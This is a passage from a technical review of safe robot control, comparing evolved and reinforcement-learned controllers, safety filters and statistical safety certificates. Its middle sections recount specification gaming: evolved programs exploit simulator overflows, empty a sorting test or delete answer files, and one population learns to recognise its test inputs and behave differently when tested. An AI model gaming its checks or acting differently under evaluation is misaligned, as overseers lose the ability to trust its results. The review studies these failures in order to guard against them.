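| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Safety reward only | Not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | Not tested | 51.4% |

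A controller trained with the filter but no safety reward did worse after the filter was removed than one that had never had a filter. Its training had not included the consequences of the unsafe actions it proposed. The safety reward fixed most of this, and worked almost as well alone as with the filter. When the robot's movements were noisy, the combination succeeded 91.7% of the time, against 87.6% for the reward alone. The combination also prevented violations during training. Even so, removing the filter from the best controller raised its failure rate from 1% to about 7%.

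The humanoid, a Unitree G1, trained in simulation and then ran without a filter. It steered around obstacles even when its operators told it to walk into them. It also climbed stairs 30 cm high using only its sense of its own joints and movement, whereas with a controller that lacked the safety training, it caught its feet and stumbled. These demonstrations show that the method can work on a complicated machine, but they do not establish how often it fails. *HULK* (2026), which trains a humanoid for forceful tasks in the same way, states that the deployed controller does not inherit the filter's guarantee.

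Later tests with several robots were less successful. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) applied CBF-RL to simulated robots that sensed only their surroundings and controlled their acceleration. A single robot among four obstacles had a collision in 2.7% of episodes, but a group of three had one in 44%. Yang and colleagues had designed CBF-RL for one robot, so the group was a harder test than it was meant for. SAC did far worse, with collisions in 98% of episodes once the filter it had trained with was removed.

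Gadipudi and colleagues attribute part of this to action aliasing. When the filter corrects an unsafe proposal and the result is good, the critic learns to overvalue the proposal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the critic on the action the machine carried out, so that it doesn't credit results to actions the machine never took. PPO, however, has to learn from the actions its policy proposed. This is consistent as long as the filter remains part of the environment, but the critic's predictions are wrong for a machine without the filter.

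The other cause is that a good filter prevents near-collisions, so the controller never learns how to get out of one. Gadipudi and colleagues therefore train only on executed actions and also generate artificial near-collisions, so that no robot has to enter these states. They compute the filter's action in each one and train the controller to imitate it.

Their controllers had no collisions in 1,800 episodes with local sensing, 300 in each of six settings. For any one setting, this supports a failure rate below about 1% at 95% confidence. They also prove a limit on how far imperfect imitation can take a robot past its safety margin. With a barrier gain of 2, the robot crosses the margin by at most 0.05 if it never approaches an obstacle more than 0.1 faster than the filter would allow. The proof covers robots that control their speed directly, and it requires the 0.1 limit to hold in every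 state they reach, which training on sampled states does not ensure.

### Which of these problems reach evolution

The optimality part of Oh and colleagues' theorem also applies to evolved controllers, because it compares the best returns in two decision processes, whatever method is used to find them. An evolutionary search that scores every candidate through a perfect filter can therefore still reach the best safe return. A strict filter lowers the best return available to it, just as it does for reinforcement learning. The convergence part is less helpful, since evolution usually has no proof that it will reach the best controller.

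Evolution also avoids some of the learning problems. An evolution strategy has no critic to overvalue unsafe proposals and needs no gradient through the filter. It scores whole runs, so a candidate that wastes time by repeatedly pushing against the filter gets a lower score and is less likely to be selected. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) already uses an evolution strategy this way, scoring a network by the trajectories of the larger controller it is part of.

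Aliasing still affects evolution, because different controllers can get the same score. Suppose again that the limit is 0.2, the best speed is 0.1 and the current controller proposes 0.5. If an evolution strategy tries 0.4 and 0.6, the filter reduces both to 0.2, so the scores tie and the controller does not change. If it tries 0.1 and 0.9, the filter passes 0.1 and reduces 0.9 to 0.2, so the scores differ and the search moves towards the slower speed. Evolution can therefore find improvements outside the flat region if its random changes are large enough, whereas a gradient measures only the slope at the current point. However, larger changes also make the search less precise elsewhere.

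The effect also depends on the type of filter. A filter that returns the closest safe action preserves differences between candidates along the safety limit, so selection can still act on them. Switching to a backup controller erases every difference while the backup is in control. If the backup is in control for 90% of a run, selection can act directly on only the remaining 10%.

In a genetic algorithm, selection cannot remove mutations that change only proposals the filter blocks, so these mutations can build up. After many generations, the population may propose wild actions in the states where the filter protects it. This follows from how selection works, but experiments that measure it seem to be lacking. The collapse of Yang and colleagues' filter-only controller suggests that such a population could also collapse if its filter were removed.

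A genetic algorithm can break these ties without penalising interventions, by comparing candidates by reward and counting interventions only when the rewards are equal. This requires no penalty weight and never gives up reward for fewer interventions. Exact ties are rare in a noisy simulator, so the designer would have to run all candidates in the same scenarios or treat small differences in reward as ties.

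## What selection does to a safety test

The certificates described earlier assume that a controller was fixed before its test began. Evolutionary search tests many controllers and keeps the ones that pass, which weakens the test in two ways. An unsafe controller may pass by luck, which becomes more likely as the search tries more controllers. A controller may also pass every time because it exploits an error in the simulator or a gap in the safety rule. Running more scenarios solves the first problem but not the second.

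### Passing by luck

Suppose a controller passes only if it completes 459 random scenarios without a violation, which is enough to certify a failure rate of at most 1% with 99% confidence. A controller that fails in just over 1% of scenarios should be rejected, but it passes about 1% of the time. If a search produces 100 such controllers and tests each on its own 459 scenarios, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

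A pass is even weaker evidence of safety when safe controllers are rare. Suppose 990 of 1,000 candidates each fail in just over 1% of scenarios and the other 10 never fail. About 10 of the unsafe candidates will pass along with the 10 safe ones, so a controller picked at random from those that passed has about a 50% chance of being safe.

The standard correction divides δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates, each unsafe one may pass with a probability of at most 0.01%, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 1%. This raises the requirement from 459 clean runs per candidate to 917. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (Alamo, Tempo and colleagues, 2013) shows that the requirement grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. A million candidates would need only 1,833 clean runs each, and all the candidates could use the same scenarios.

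After such a correction, the designer can choose any controller that passed, even if the choice depends on the test results. *StreamLTT* (2026) proves this for its own tests. But the list of candidates has to be complete before testing starts. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026), which applies the same correction to medical decisions, warns that adding candidates after looking at the failures would require a new argument.

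Evolution adds candidates in this way, because each generation descends from the controllers that did well in the last one. If every generation faces the same scenarios, the correction has to count every controller the search could have produced. This count is possible for the pole-balancing networks that Sazonov and colleagues encoded in 1,056 bits. There are 2¹⁰⁵⁶ of them, and by the same formula, about 73,300 scenarios would cover them all, however often the search reused those scenarios.

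Testing the final controller on fresh scenarios takes much less work. *Available Guardrails* (2026) proves, for a related kind of certificate, that when the scenarios are fresh, earlier selection affects which candidate gets certified but not the confidence level. The final test needs a correction only if it is repeated.

### Repeated rounds in SMC-ES

SMC-ES draws fresh scenarios for every test and sets ε and δ to 1% each time, but it may test many controllers before one passes. The proof by Curcio and colleagues that the returned controller's certificate is valid relies on a theorem about a single test and does not correct for earlier rounds. If each of 20 rounds had a 1% chance of passing an unsafe controller, the total risk would be about 18%.

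The test is much stricter than it needs to be for one round. Controllers had to pass well over 1,000 scenarios in a row, and one that fails in just over 1% of scenarios would pass them all less than 0.005% of the time. The total risk of passing such a controller therefore stays below 1% for about 230 rounds. Each round includes a new optimisation, so few searches are likely to last that long. The certificate probably covers the whole search because of the extra scenarios, not because of the published proof. Curr-ES repeats the loop each time it enlarges the operating region, so it uses up this margin faster.

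Alamo and colleagues give a correction that works without knowing the number of rounds in advance. Round k receives a share 6/(π²k²) of δ, and these shares add up to 1 however long the search continues. If the test allows no failures, round k needs about

(1/ε) ln(π²k²/(6δ))

fresh scenarios. With ε = δ = 1%, this gives 511 in the first round, 971 in the tenth and 1,432 in the hundredth.

Tests that allow no failures can also reject every acceptable controller. In one of Alamo and colleagues' examples, the limit on the failure rate is 10%, and the best possible design fails 7.4% of the time. At their 99.99% confidence level, the formula above requires 98 runs without a failure in the first round, which the best design would achieve about once in 1,900 attempts. Later rounds are even harder to pass. They solve this by allowing more failures as the rounds go on and increasing the number of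 scenarios to compensate.

Checking the result repeatedly within one test also makes a lucky pass more likely. Belzner and Wirsing update their confidence after every episode and stop when it reaches 98%. A controller just below their required success rate of 85% has a 2.0% chance of passing after 24 clean episodes. If it fails once in those 24, it can still pass by completing the next 12 without a failure, which raises its total chance to 3.2%, and later episodes raise it further. Their Bayesian confidence averages over all possible success rates, so it doesn't limit the chance of wrongly passing a controller just below the threshold.

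### When scenarios are scarce

A simulator can generate fresh scenarios cheaply, but engineers who rely on recorded disturbances may have only a few hundred. A held-out test then has a high cost, because scenarios reserved for the test can't be used to improve the controller. Paccagnan, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Pick-to-Learn for Systems and Control*, present a method that uses every scenario for both purposes:

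1. Start with any controller and an empty training list.
2. Run the controller on every scenario that is not on the list, and add the one with the worst failure.
3. Train a new controller on the list.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the controller passes every scenario that is not on the list.

The loop resembles SMC-ES, except that the pool of scenarios is fixed. One certificate covers all the rounds. It works with any training algorithm, including an evolutionary one, as long as the final controller depends only on the scenarios in the list. A shorter list gives a stronger certificate. With 1,000 scenarios and 99% confidence, Paccagnan and colleagues' formula limits the failure rate to about 2.5% if the final list has 10 scenarios, and to 13.7% if it has 100. A controller that passed 1,000 new scenarios would have a limit of 0.46%, so drawing new scenarios is better when a simulator can supply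 them.

Like a held-out test, the method needs independent scenarios from the distribution the controller will face in use, so recordings from a calm summer do not cover winter storms.

### Passing the test as written

A test can satisfy all of these statistical requirements and still pass controllers of little use. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) evaluated three Lagrangian-trained controllers on a simulated navigation task, using 256 starting conditions not used in development. An earlier study had counted a run as a success only if the robot reached its goal before incurring any cost, and could not certify a success rate of 50%. The new test also accepted runs in which the robot incurred no cost for 500 steps but did not reach the goal, and these made up most of the certified successes.

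The controllers in that experiment had not trained on the test. A search that does optimise for a test or score can find much stranger ways to succeed. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers. In one, Robert Feldt evolved software to control the braking of a cable that brings aircraft to a halt when they land on a carrier. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost immediately. They applied a force so large that the number overflowed and sometimes became zero, so the simulator recorded no stress on the aircraft or pilot. New scenarios run in the same simulator could have repeated the error.

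Another team evolved soft robots in a simulator that used longer time steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells, which sank into the ground between steps. The simulator corrected this by pushing them out, and the robots used the energy from each push to move quickly across the ground.

Some evolved programs exploited the scoring code instead of the physics. One was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program but made it return an empty list, which the test counted as correctly sorted. Another deleted the files that held the correct answers, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to every program in the population. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions, so the collection shows that such exploits are possible but not how often they occur.

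Reinforcement learning can also exploit a badly written reward or cost. In two earlier examples, robots trained with a Lagrangian method learned to stand still, and a cart-pole controller let the pole fall where the rule did not count it as unsafe.

A reward can also make it too easy for a controller to trade safety for performance. The standard reward for several simulated walking and hopping robots includes a bonus for every step in a healthy state, so a controller can make up for an occasional fall by moving faster. Curcio and colleagues ran their safety test on 22 publicly available controllers trained by gradient-based methods with this kind of reward, and only four passed. The other 18 do not necessarily fail in more than 1% of runs, because the test also rejects many controllers with lower failure rates, but the bonus clearly did not make the controllers reliably safe.

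### What the search can exploit

A candidate test is vulnerable to selection. A controller that passes only because of a simulator error survives and reproduces just like one that is safe. Mutation can also find an isolated flaw in the simulator without any gradual improvement leading to it. SMC-ES gives selection more opportunity to exploit simulator errors than a pass-or-fail test would, because it uses simulated rewards and violations at every step of the search as well as in the final test.

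Gradient updates can lead a controller to exploit a flaw in its cost function through many small changes, because each update moves it towards actions with higher predicted reward or lower predicted cost. The learner first needs experience near the flaw, or a forecast that points towards it, so it may miss an isolated flaw that a large mutation would find. But it can reach a flaw without a lucky mutation if each small step towards it improves the predicted reward or cost.

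Selection is much less likely to undermine an action filter with a sound proof. The proof holds for any controller, so testing a million of them does not weaken it. A search can get past the filter only through an error in the filter's model or safety rule.

But optimisation can make such errors more dangerous. Suppose a filter does not account for the slope from the reachability example, which weakens the robot's braking. At a distance of 0.5 from the wall, it then allows speeds of up to 1, although only 0.89 is safe. A slow controller might never reach speeds between 0.89 and 1 there. A controller that is rewarded for speed and trained in a simulator with the same error will learn to drive at the filter's limit, so it will crash into the real wall.

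### Catching exploits

Training on counterexamples removes the failures that a test detects. An exploit that passes the test produces no counterexample, so a person has to notice it and correct the simulator or the score. One correction may not be enough. When William Punch and a group of physicists tried to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, the search placed all the atoms at the same point. After the physicists changed their model to forbid this, the search found an arrangement that broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

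Held-out tests can catch controllers that have adapted to particular training scenarios, but the tests must look like normal operation. Charles Ofria wanted to prevent self-copying computer programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He measured each mutant in a separate test environment and removed those that copied faster than their parents. The programs evolved to recognise the test's unchanging inputs and to stop copying when they received them.

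Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Seven independent tests would have reduced this to less than 1%, but catching a program that performed them less often would take more tests. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking how fast each line of programs copied itself in the normal environment and removing any that became faster than their ancestors. For a controller, the equivalent is monitoring after deployment, which can catch a fault that the test missed, but possibly only after an accident.

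An independent simulator, written by a different team with different numerical methods, is unlikely to contain the same overflow or collision bug. It would probably have exposed the carrier-landing software on the first run. But both teams may use the same wrong friction value, and neither simulator would reveal that error. The second simulator also loses its independence if engineers repeatedly adjust the search based on its results.

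A proof, where one is possible, covers every scenario the model allows, so a controller can't pass by luck. A proof from the equations of motion would also have ruled out the carrier-landing software, because the force is enormous in exact arithmetic. It would not account for differences between the equations and the real aircraft, or for anything the designers want but left out of the rule. For example, if the hazards don't move, a robot that starts clear of them and stands still provably incurs no cost for 500 steps. The SMC-ES certificate also requires a minimum reward, so it can exclude such a robot if standing still earns less than that.

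## Direct comparisons of evolved and reinforcement-learned controllers

Few researchers have run evolved and reinforcement-learned controllers on the same tasks under the same safety rules. The three most notable comparisons all favour evolution, and each was run by researchers presenting their own evolutionary method. The value of these comparisons depends on whether both kinds of controller had the same safeguards, safety target, computing time and tuning effort.

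### The same safeguards on three toy problems

Robinette, Hamilton and Johnson (2023), in *Self-Preserving Genetic Algorithms for Safe Learning in Discrete Action Spaces*, applied the same safeguards to a genetic algorithm and to PPO. The safeguards were an action mask and a simplex filter that used its backup controller only if the predicted next state would break the safety rule. Both learners lost points whenever they triggered a safeguard.

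In the cart-pole task, the cart had to stay within a limit for up to 200 steps. The limit ranged from 1.5 units either side of the centre down to 0.25. In the frozen lake task, a character had to cross a square grid to a goal without stepping into a hole, for a return of 1. In the knapsack task, the controller had to pack the most valuable load it could without exceeding a weight limit. Six cart-pole limits, three grid sizes and three sets of items, each with two safeguards, made 24 cases. The genetic algorithm bred 30 networks at a time, each with a single hidden layer of 16 units. PPO ran with the default settings of a standard software library. These are nine of the cases:

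| Task | Safeguard | Training time, genetic algorithm | Training time, PPO | Return, genetic algorithm | Return, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, limit 1.5 | Filter | 11 s | 178 s | 200 | 198.8 |
| Cart-pole, limit 0.25 | Filter | 13 s | 150 s | 158.5 | 199.9 |
| Cart-pole, limit 0.5 | Mask | 168 s | 159 s | 200 | 196.4 |
| Lake, 8 × 8 | Filter | 5 s | 18,345 s | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Lake, 8 × 8 | Mask | 9 s | 109 s | 1.0 | 1.0 |
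| Lake, 32 × 32 | Filter | 55 s | 20,274 s | 0.54 | 0.0 |
| Lake, 32 × 32 | Mask | 20 s | 5,323 s | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Knapsack, 50 items | Filter | 51 s | 15,493 s | 95 | 102 |
| Knapsack, 50 items | Mask | 21 s | 458 s | 94 | 103 |

The two methods were almost equally safe. PPO's controllers took only safe actions in all 24 cases, and the evolved controllers did so in 23. The returns were within 2% of each other in 17 cases. Of the other seven, PPO had the higher return in five and the genetic algorithm in two.

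The one lapse in safety came at the tightest cart-pole limit with the filter on, where only 96.1% of the evolved controller's actions were safe. Its episodes lasted about 158 steps, so it spent roughly six steps per episode outside the limit. The filter can't reliably prevent this because it checks the next state against the limit rather than a safe set. The backup may therefore take over too late to stop the cart. As a result, the cart-pole safety scores depend heavily on how well each controller learned to stay near the centre.

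PPO did worst on the largest lake with the filter, where it earned nothing in the test after more than five and a half hours of training. The usual version of this task gives no reward until the character reaches the goal, and PPO explores by varying individual moves, which makes the character wander. A randomly generated network is more likely to keep moving in one direction, which helps on a large grid. The routes across the 16 × 16 lake fit this explanation, since the evolved controller changed direction twice and PPO's did so 14 times. The filter also seems to have made exploration harder, since PPO solved the largest lake when it used the mask.

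Both of these failures could be partly bad luck, because Robinette and colleagues trained five controllers for each case but tested only one of the five, over 500 episodes.

### What the 55-fold speed-up measures

Robinette and colleagues report that the genetic algorithm trained 55 times faster than PPO on average. This figure is a geometric mean, which keeps a few huge ratios from dominating, and it gives equal weight to six groups, one for each combination of task and safeguard. Speedups in individual cases range from 0.95, where PPO was slightly faster, to 3,341. Weighting all 24 cases equally gives a mean of about 32, and the 12 cart-pole cases alone give about 6.

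The largest ratios come from cases in which PPO trained for hours with the filter. On the smallest lake, PPO took 168 times as long with the filter as with the mask, yet both controllers earned a perfect return. PPO may have found a good route long before training ended. Training could stop early only if the average return over the last 30 training steps reached the highest possible score, and a single failed episode on the lake keeps the average below it.

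The genetic algorithm had an easier stopping rule than PPO. It counted only the best of its 30 networks in each generation and scored each network on one episode. If every network succeeded one time in five, the chance that at least one of the 30 would succeed is 99.9%, and the chance that this would happen in 30 generations in a row is about 96%. The genetic algorithm would then stop, while PPO with the same success rate would have to continue. Robinette and colleagues acknowledge the difference and argue that each rule suits its method, since mutation always produces some poor networks. That is reasonable, but it means that the two training times are times to reach different standards of performance.

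The final choice of network also depended on a single episode, so a mediocre controller could be chosen by luck. This may be why two of the evolved cart-pole controllers scored only 158.5 and 166.5 in testing. In most cases the evolved controllers were good, so the easier rule affects the claim about speed more than the claim about quality.

Robinette and colleagues did not tune either learner. They kept the genetic algorithm's settings because those worked well in every experiment, while PPO used general-purpose defaults. They also measured wall-clock time rather than simulated steps, so the result includes the overheads of two different programs. The experiment shows that a genetic algorithm can solve small problems in seconds behind a mask or a simple filter, but not that PPO needs 55 times as long to learn an equally good controller.

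### Zero violations against a budget of 25

The SMC-ES experiments used much harder tasks. SMC-ES returns only controllers that pass its test without a violation. Curcio and colleagues ran it on six simulated robots that earn more reward for moving faster but must stay below a speed limit. They compared their results with the scores that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published in *Safety-Gymnasium* for eight constrained methods on the same tasks.

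In the table, the figures for SMC-ES are minimum returns that its certificates guarantee. The figures for the constrained methods are average returns, with average costs in brackets. CUP stands for constrained update projection.

| Robot | SMC-ES, no violations | Constrained method with the lowest cost | Constrained method with the highest return within its budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 6,288 | PID Lagrangian: 6,621 (0) | PID Lagrangian: 6,621 (0) |
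| Ant | 3,016 | Trust-region Lagrangian: 3,157 (3.6) | CUP: 3,297 (23.6) |
| Walker2d | 3,099 | RCPO: 3,072 (3.7) | Trust-region Lagrangian: 3,210 (19.2) |
| Hopper | 1,574 | CUP: 1,716 (5.4) | CUP: 1,716 (5.4) |
| HalfCheetah | 2,956 | PPO Lagrangian: 3,025 (0) | PID Lagrangian: 3,337 (1.1) |
| Swimmer | 158 | Projection-based CPO: 60 (17.3) | PID Lagrangian: 109 (22.9) |

Curcio and colleagues rank the methods by violations and use reward only to break ties. SMC-ES comes first on four of the six robots. On the other two, a constrained method also had no violations and got a higher reward than SMC-ES, by 5% on Humanoid and 2% on HalfCheetah.

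The ranking is unfair to the constrained methods because they were not trained to reach zero cost. Ji and colleagues gave all eight a cost limit of 25 per episode. The documentation of their software, SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, shows the same limit in its sample code and gives a training length of 10 million steps. Training a Lagrangian method with this limit does not push it to remove the last few violations. The methods met the limit in 44 of the 48 combinations of method and robot, on tasks where unconstrained PPO had costs of 171 to 960.

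Curcio and colleagues note that these methods are not designed for zero violations, but did not retrain them with a stricter budget. The result is hard to predict. With a budget of exactly zero, an ordinary Lagrangian update would raise the penalty weight after every violation and could never lower it, because the cost cannot be negative, so the robots might become overcautious. A budget of 1, or a slightly lower speed limit during training, might work better. Several published costs are already below 6, so some of these methods might reach zero with little loss of reward.

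In other respects the comparison disadvantages SMC-ES. Its controllers also had to keep their robots from falling, where falling was possible, while the published costs cover only speed. A guaranteed minimum is a stricter measure than an average, so the small gap on HalfCheetah might disappear if both sides reported averages. Zero cost in Ji and colleagues' results is also much weaker evidence of safety than an SMC-ES certificate. Their averages come from ten assessment runs with several random seeds, and even 30 runs without a violation would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 14% at 99% confidence.

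The result on Swimmer probably has little to do with safety, since SMC-ES guaranteed a return of 158 there and PPO earned only 121 with no constraint at all. PPO seems not to have found a good way to swim. Discounting may explain part of the gap, because all the methods that Ji and colleagues tested use a discount factor of 0.99, while SMC-ES uses no discount.

Small differences in the table mean little, because SMC-ES has only one figure for each robot and no measure of how much that figure would vary between searches. When Curcio and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1% noise on the sensors and motors, the guaranteed return rose slightly on Humanoid and Hopper. Noise should not make a task easier, so repeated searches probably differ by at least a few per cent. On Swimmer, noise reduced the guaranteed return by 40%, to 94.

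### Ready-made controllers under the same test

Putting two controllers through the same test is a fairer way to compare their safety. Curcio and colleagues did this with ready-made controllers from RL Baselines3 Zoo, a public collection, on four robots that can fall. The controllers only had to stay upright, with no minimum reward. Four of the 22 gradient-trained controllers passed, as did two of the three trained with augmented random search, a close relative of the evolution strategy in SMC-ES. A difference this large would arise about 13% of the time if the training method had no effect, so it is weak evidence for evolution.

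Results varied widely by robot, with four of the seven Hopper controllers passing but none of the four Humanoid controllers. None of these controllers had been trained under a hard safety constraint, and the comparison did not include the eight constrained methods. It therefore doesn't show whether constrained training would have made the robots more reliable.

Curcio and colleagues also compared returns on these four robots without a speed limit. On Humanoid, SMC-ES guaranteed a return of 12,240, above the best published average of 11,888 among ten reinforcement learning methods. On Ant it guaranteed 6,505, well below the best average of 10,133. A controller required never to fall can evidently still earn high reward, but some of the fastest controllers may fall occasionally.

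### The computing bill

SMC-ES took roughly 10,900 single-core hours for the Humanoid, while four reinforcement learning methods took between 5 and 20 hours each on a desktop computer with one graphics card. The gap was similar for the other robots. For Hopper, SMC-ES took 2,891 hours and the reinforcement learning methods took 4 to 18.

An hour on one core is much less computation than an hour on a graphics card, so dividing these numbers exaggerates the difference. Each machine in the cluster that Curcio and colleagues used had 32 cores. One of these machines would need about 340 hours for the Humanoid, 17 to 68 times as long as the desktop computer. But a team with access to a 1,000-core cluster would wait about as long for either kind of controller.

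The shorter times are for methods without safety constraints. Ji and colleagues did not publish training times for the constrained methods, and Curcio and colleagues assume those times would be similar.

A reinforcement learning run needs less computation, so in a comparison with equal computation an engineer could train many controllers from different random seeds, test each one and keep one that passes, correcting for the number of attempts. If one training run in ten produced a controller that could pass, 22 runs would give a 90% chance of finding at least one. At 20 hours each, they would take 440 hours on the desktop computer, not much more than SMC-ES would need on a 32-core machine. The true share of passing controllers is unknown and could be close to zero for the Humanoid, in which case this strategy would fail.

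### Very small networks

The strongest results for evolution come from *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control*, published in October 2026. The researchers wanted networks small enough for a cheap microcontroller, so they trained ones with two hidden layers of 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 units each. The smallest cart-pole network has about 19 parameters, and the largest quadrotor network has about 1,600. Robotics researchers often use networks with hundreds of thousands.

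They compared the evolution strategy from Curr-ES with a Lagrangian version of SAC. They also tried both methods with a fixed linear controller, derived from an approximate model of the machine. The network then only had to learn a correction to the linear controller's action. The table gives the number of network sizes, out of five, for which each method produced a controller that passed the statistical test:

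| Task | Actions per second | Evolution strategy | Evolution strategy with linear controller | Lagrangian SAC | Lagrangian SAC with linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Cart-pole | 100 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Quadrotor | 50 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Quadrotor | 100 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

In total, the evolution strategy passed in 17 of 20 cases alone and in all 20 with the linear controller. Lagrangian SAC passed in 1 case alone and in 5 with the linear controller, even though its test was easier. Its controllers only had to avoid violations from starting states in the original operating region. The evolved controllers also had to earn a guaranteed minimum return, and most did so over a much larger region.

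The linear controller helped both methods but caused problems in the hardware trials. With it, Lagrangian SAC passed in half of the cart-pole cases, which suggests that part of the algorithm's difficulty was finding a reasonable controller to begin with.

### Why small networks suit an evolution strategy

Each pair of trials in an evolution strategy measures the slope of the score along only one random direction, so a network with more weights needs more pairs. In an idealised search with noiseless scores, p pairs of trials and d weights, the cosine of the angle between the estimated direction and the true one is roughly

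1/√(1 + (d + 1)/p).

With 100 pairs, the estimate is about 24 degrees off for a network with 19 weights and about 76 degrees off for one with 1,600. A step that is 76 degrees off still improves the score a little, but most of the movement is in directions that don't improve it.

The quadrotor results fit this account. Among the evolved controllers that passed, larger networks tended to have smaller certified regions, which *Micro Neural Policies* attributes to poor estimates of the search direction. Networks could also be too small, as those with 2 units per layer failed at both control rates and those with 4 units failed at 50 actions per second.

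Gradient-based learning, by contrast, is usually easier with extra weights, because they provide more ways to reduce the error from any starting point. *Micro Neural Policies* gives this as a reason to expect reinforcement learning to work poorly in very small networks. However, the experiment did not include a large network trained with Lagrangian SAC, so it can't show how much of the failure came from the network's size.

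*Micro Neural Policies* also argues that evolution works better than reinforcement learning at high control rates. When a controller acts 100 times per second, consecutive states are almost the same, which makes it harder for a reinforcement learner to tell which action helped. Evolution doesn't require this step. The pass counts don't test the argument well, since Lagrangian SAC passed in three cart-pole cases at each rate.

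### How strong was the opponent?

In the earlier Curr-ES study, Curcio and colleagues found that Lagrangian SAC violated the safety limits in 2.55% of cart-pole runs and 47.62% of quadrotor runs. They found no violations by the evolved controllers. That study was not about very small networks, so network size may not be the only cause of the later failures.

On the quadrotor, though, SAC with the Lagrangian penalty seems to have been a poor baseline. It violated the limits more than five times as often as SAC without the penalty, which violated them in only 8.58% of runs. The penalty should reduce violations, so its weight or some other setting was probably wrong for the task. A well-tuned version might do much better.

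Counting passes also fails to distinguish a controller that almost meets the requirement from a useless one. The cart-pole controllers that failed in 2.55% of runs and the quadrotor controllers that failed in nearly half would both count as failures.

The computing budgets were unequal again. Each Lagrangian SAC controller trained for a million steps, which took about three hours on one fast core. The evolution strategy took 1 to 4 hours for the cart-pole and sometimes more than 10 for the quadrotor, using up to 1,000 cores. The pass counts also cover only one controller per network size, so they don't show how often repeated runs would succeed. The gap between 17 passes and 1 is too large to dismiss as chance, but the evolution strategy also had far more computation.

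### The comparison that is missing

No published experiment seems to have trained evolved and reinforcement-learned controllers behind the same strong safety filter, with equal computation and tuning effort. Robinette and colleagues came closest by using the same safeguards, but their tasks were tiny and their filter checked only one step ahead. The SMC-ES and small-network experiments used harder tasks but no filter.

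*FAITH* describes a learned filter that would suit a direct comparison. In one experiment, the filter stayed fixed while PPO trained a new controller through it. The new controller scored 99.98% for safety in one environment and 100% in the other, and it performed about as well as the controller that had trained together with the filter. An evolution strategy could train a controller through the same fixed filter.

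The experimenters would have to decide what equal computation means, because reinforcement learning usually needs fewer simulated steps, while evolution spreads more easily over many processors and does less calculation per step. It would be fairest to run the comparison twice, once with equal numbers of steps and once with equal processor time. Each method should also try the same number of settings and use enough random seeds to show how much the results vary.

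Evolution might lose much of its advantage in such an experiment. Its clearest lead in the SMC-ES and small-network experiments was in passing the safety test, and a strong filter could let both kinds of controller pass. The experimenters could then compare how much reward the controllers earn, how often they need the filter, and how they behave without it.

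## Learning on the real machine or in a simulator

On a real machine, rejecting an unsafe candidate comes too late, because the candidate has already run. Designers can train on the machine and try to keep nearly every trial safe. They can also train in a simulator, but the controller is then only as good as the simulation.

### Searching when every failure does damage

*Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?* (Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez, 2022) studies searches in which an unsafe trial causes an irreversible loss. In one example, researchers searched for electrical stimulation settings that would help rats with spinal cord injuries, and a bad setting could set back an animal's recovery.

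In safe optimisation, each trial of a setting x returns a score y = f(x) + noise, where f is unknown. A trial is unsafe if y falls below a threshold h. The safety budget is the number of unsafe trials allowed before the search must stop, and it is often zero. It limits the total over the whole search, whereas a cost budget in a CMDP limits an average. The search usually starts from a few settings that engineers already know are safe.

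In 2009, researchers in evolutionary computation proposed a method for such problems called violation avoidance. Before running a new candidate, the program finds the most similar one it has already tried. If that one was unsafe, the program discards the new candidate and breeds another.

SafeOpt, which machine learning researchers introduced in 2015, uses a Gaussian process instead. This is a statistical model that predicts the score of an untried setting from the scores of tried ones, with a confidence interval that widens further from the data. SafeOpt also needs a limit L on how steeply the score can change. It repeats these steps:

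1. Fit the Gaussian process to all the scores so far.
2. Find the settings that must be safe. A setting x qualifies if some setting x′ already in the safe set satisfies l(x′) − L·d(x′, x) ≥ h, where l is the lower end of the confidence interval and d is the distance between the two settings.
3. Among these, pick out the settings that might have the best score and those that might reveal more safe settings.
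4. Try the one with the widest confidence interval.

For example, suppose a pole-balancing controller has one adjustable gain and needs a score of at least 60. At a gain of 10, the lower bound on the score is 90, and the score can change by at most 15 per unit of gain. Every gain from 8 to 12 is then safe to try, because 90 − 15 × 2 = 60. If a trial at 12 raises the lower bound there to 105, the safe range extends to 15.

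A related method, Safe-UCB, tries the safe setting with the highest upper bound. Modified versions of both methods don't use L and accept any setting whose own lower bound is at least h.

### Evolution and SafeOpt on the same problems

Kim and colleagues compared these four Gaussian-process methods with violation avoidance and with an evolutionary algorithm that ignored safety. They ran each method 20 times, allowing 100 trials per run. The test problems were two mathematical functions of two variables, so the results are only indirect evidence about controllers.

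One function has a single peak, and only the best 5% of settings counted as safe. When the safety budget was zero, only SafeOpt and Safe-UCB reached the peak efficiently. Both had an advantage because Kim and colleagues calculated L from the function itself, which engineers could not do with a real machine.

The other function has four peaks. In one experiment, unsafe settings separated all four, and the searches started from safe settings around two of the lower ones. With no limit on unsafe trials, the evolutionary algorithms found better settings than the Gaussian-process methods, and violation avoidance was able to find the highest peak. But the evolutionary algorithms made more unsafe trials than all the Gaussian-process methods except modified Safe-UCB. SafeOpt hardly improved on its starting points because its value of L came from the steep edges of the function, which made the method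 far too cautious on the gentler slopes where it was searching.

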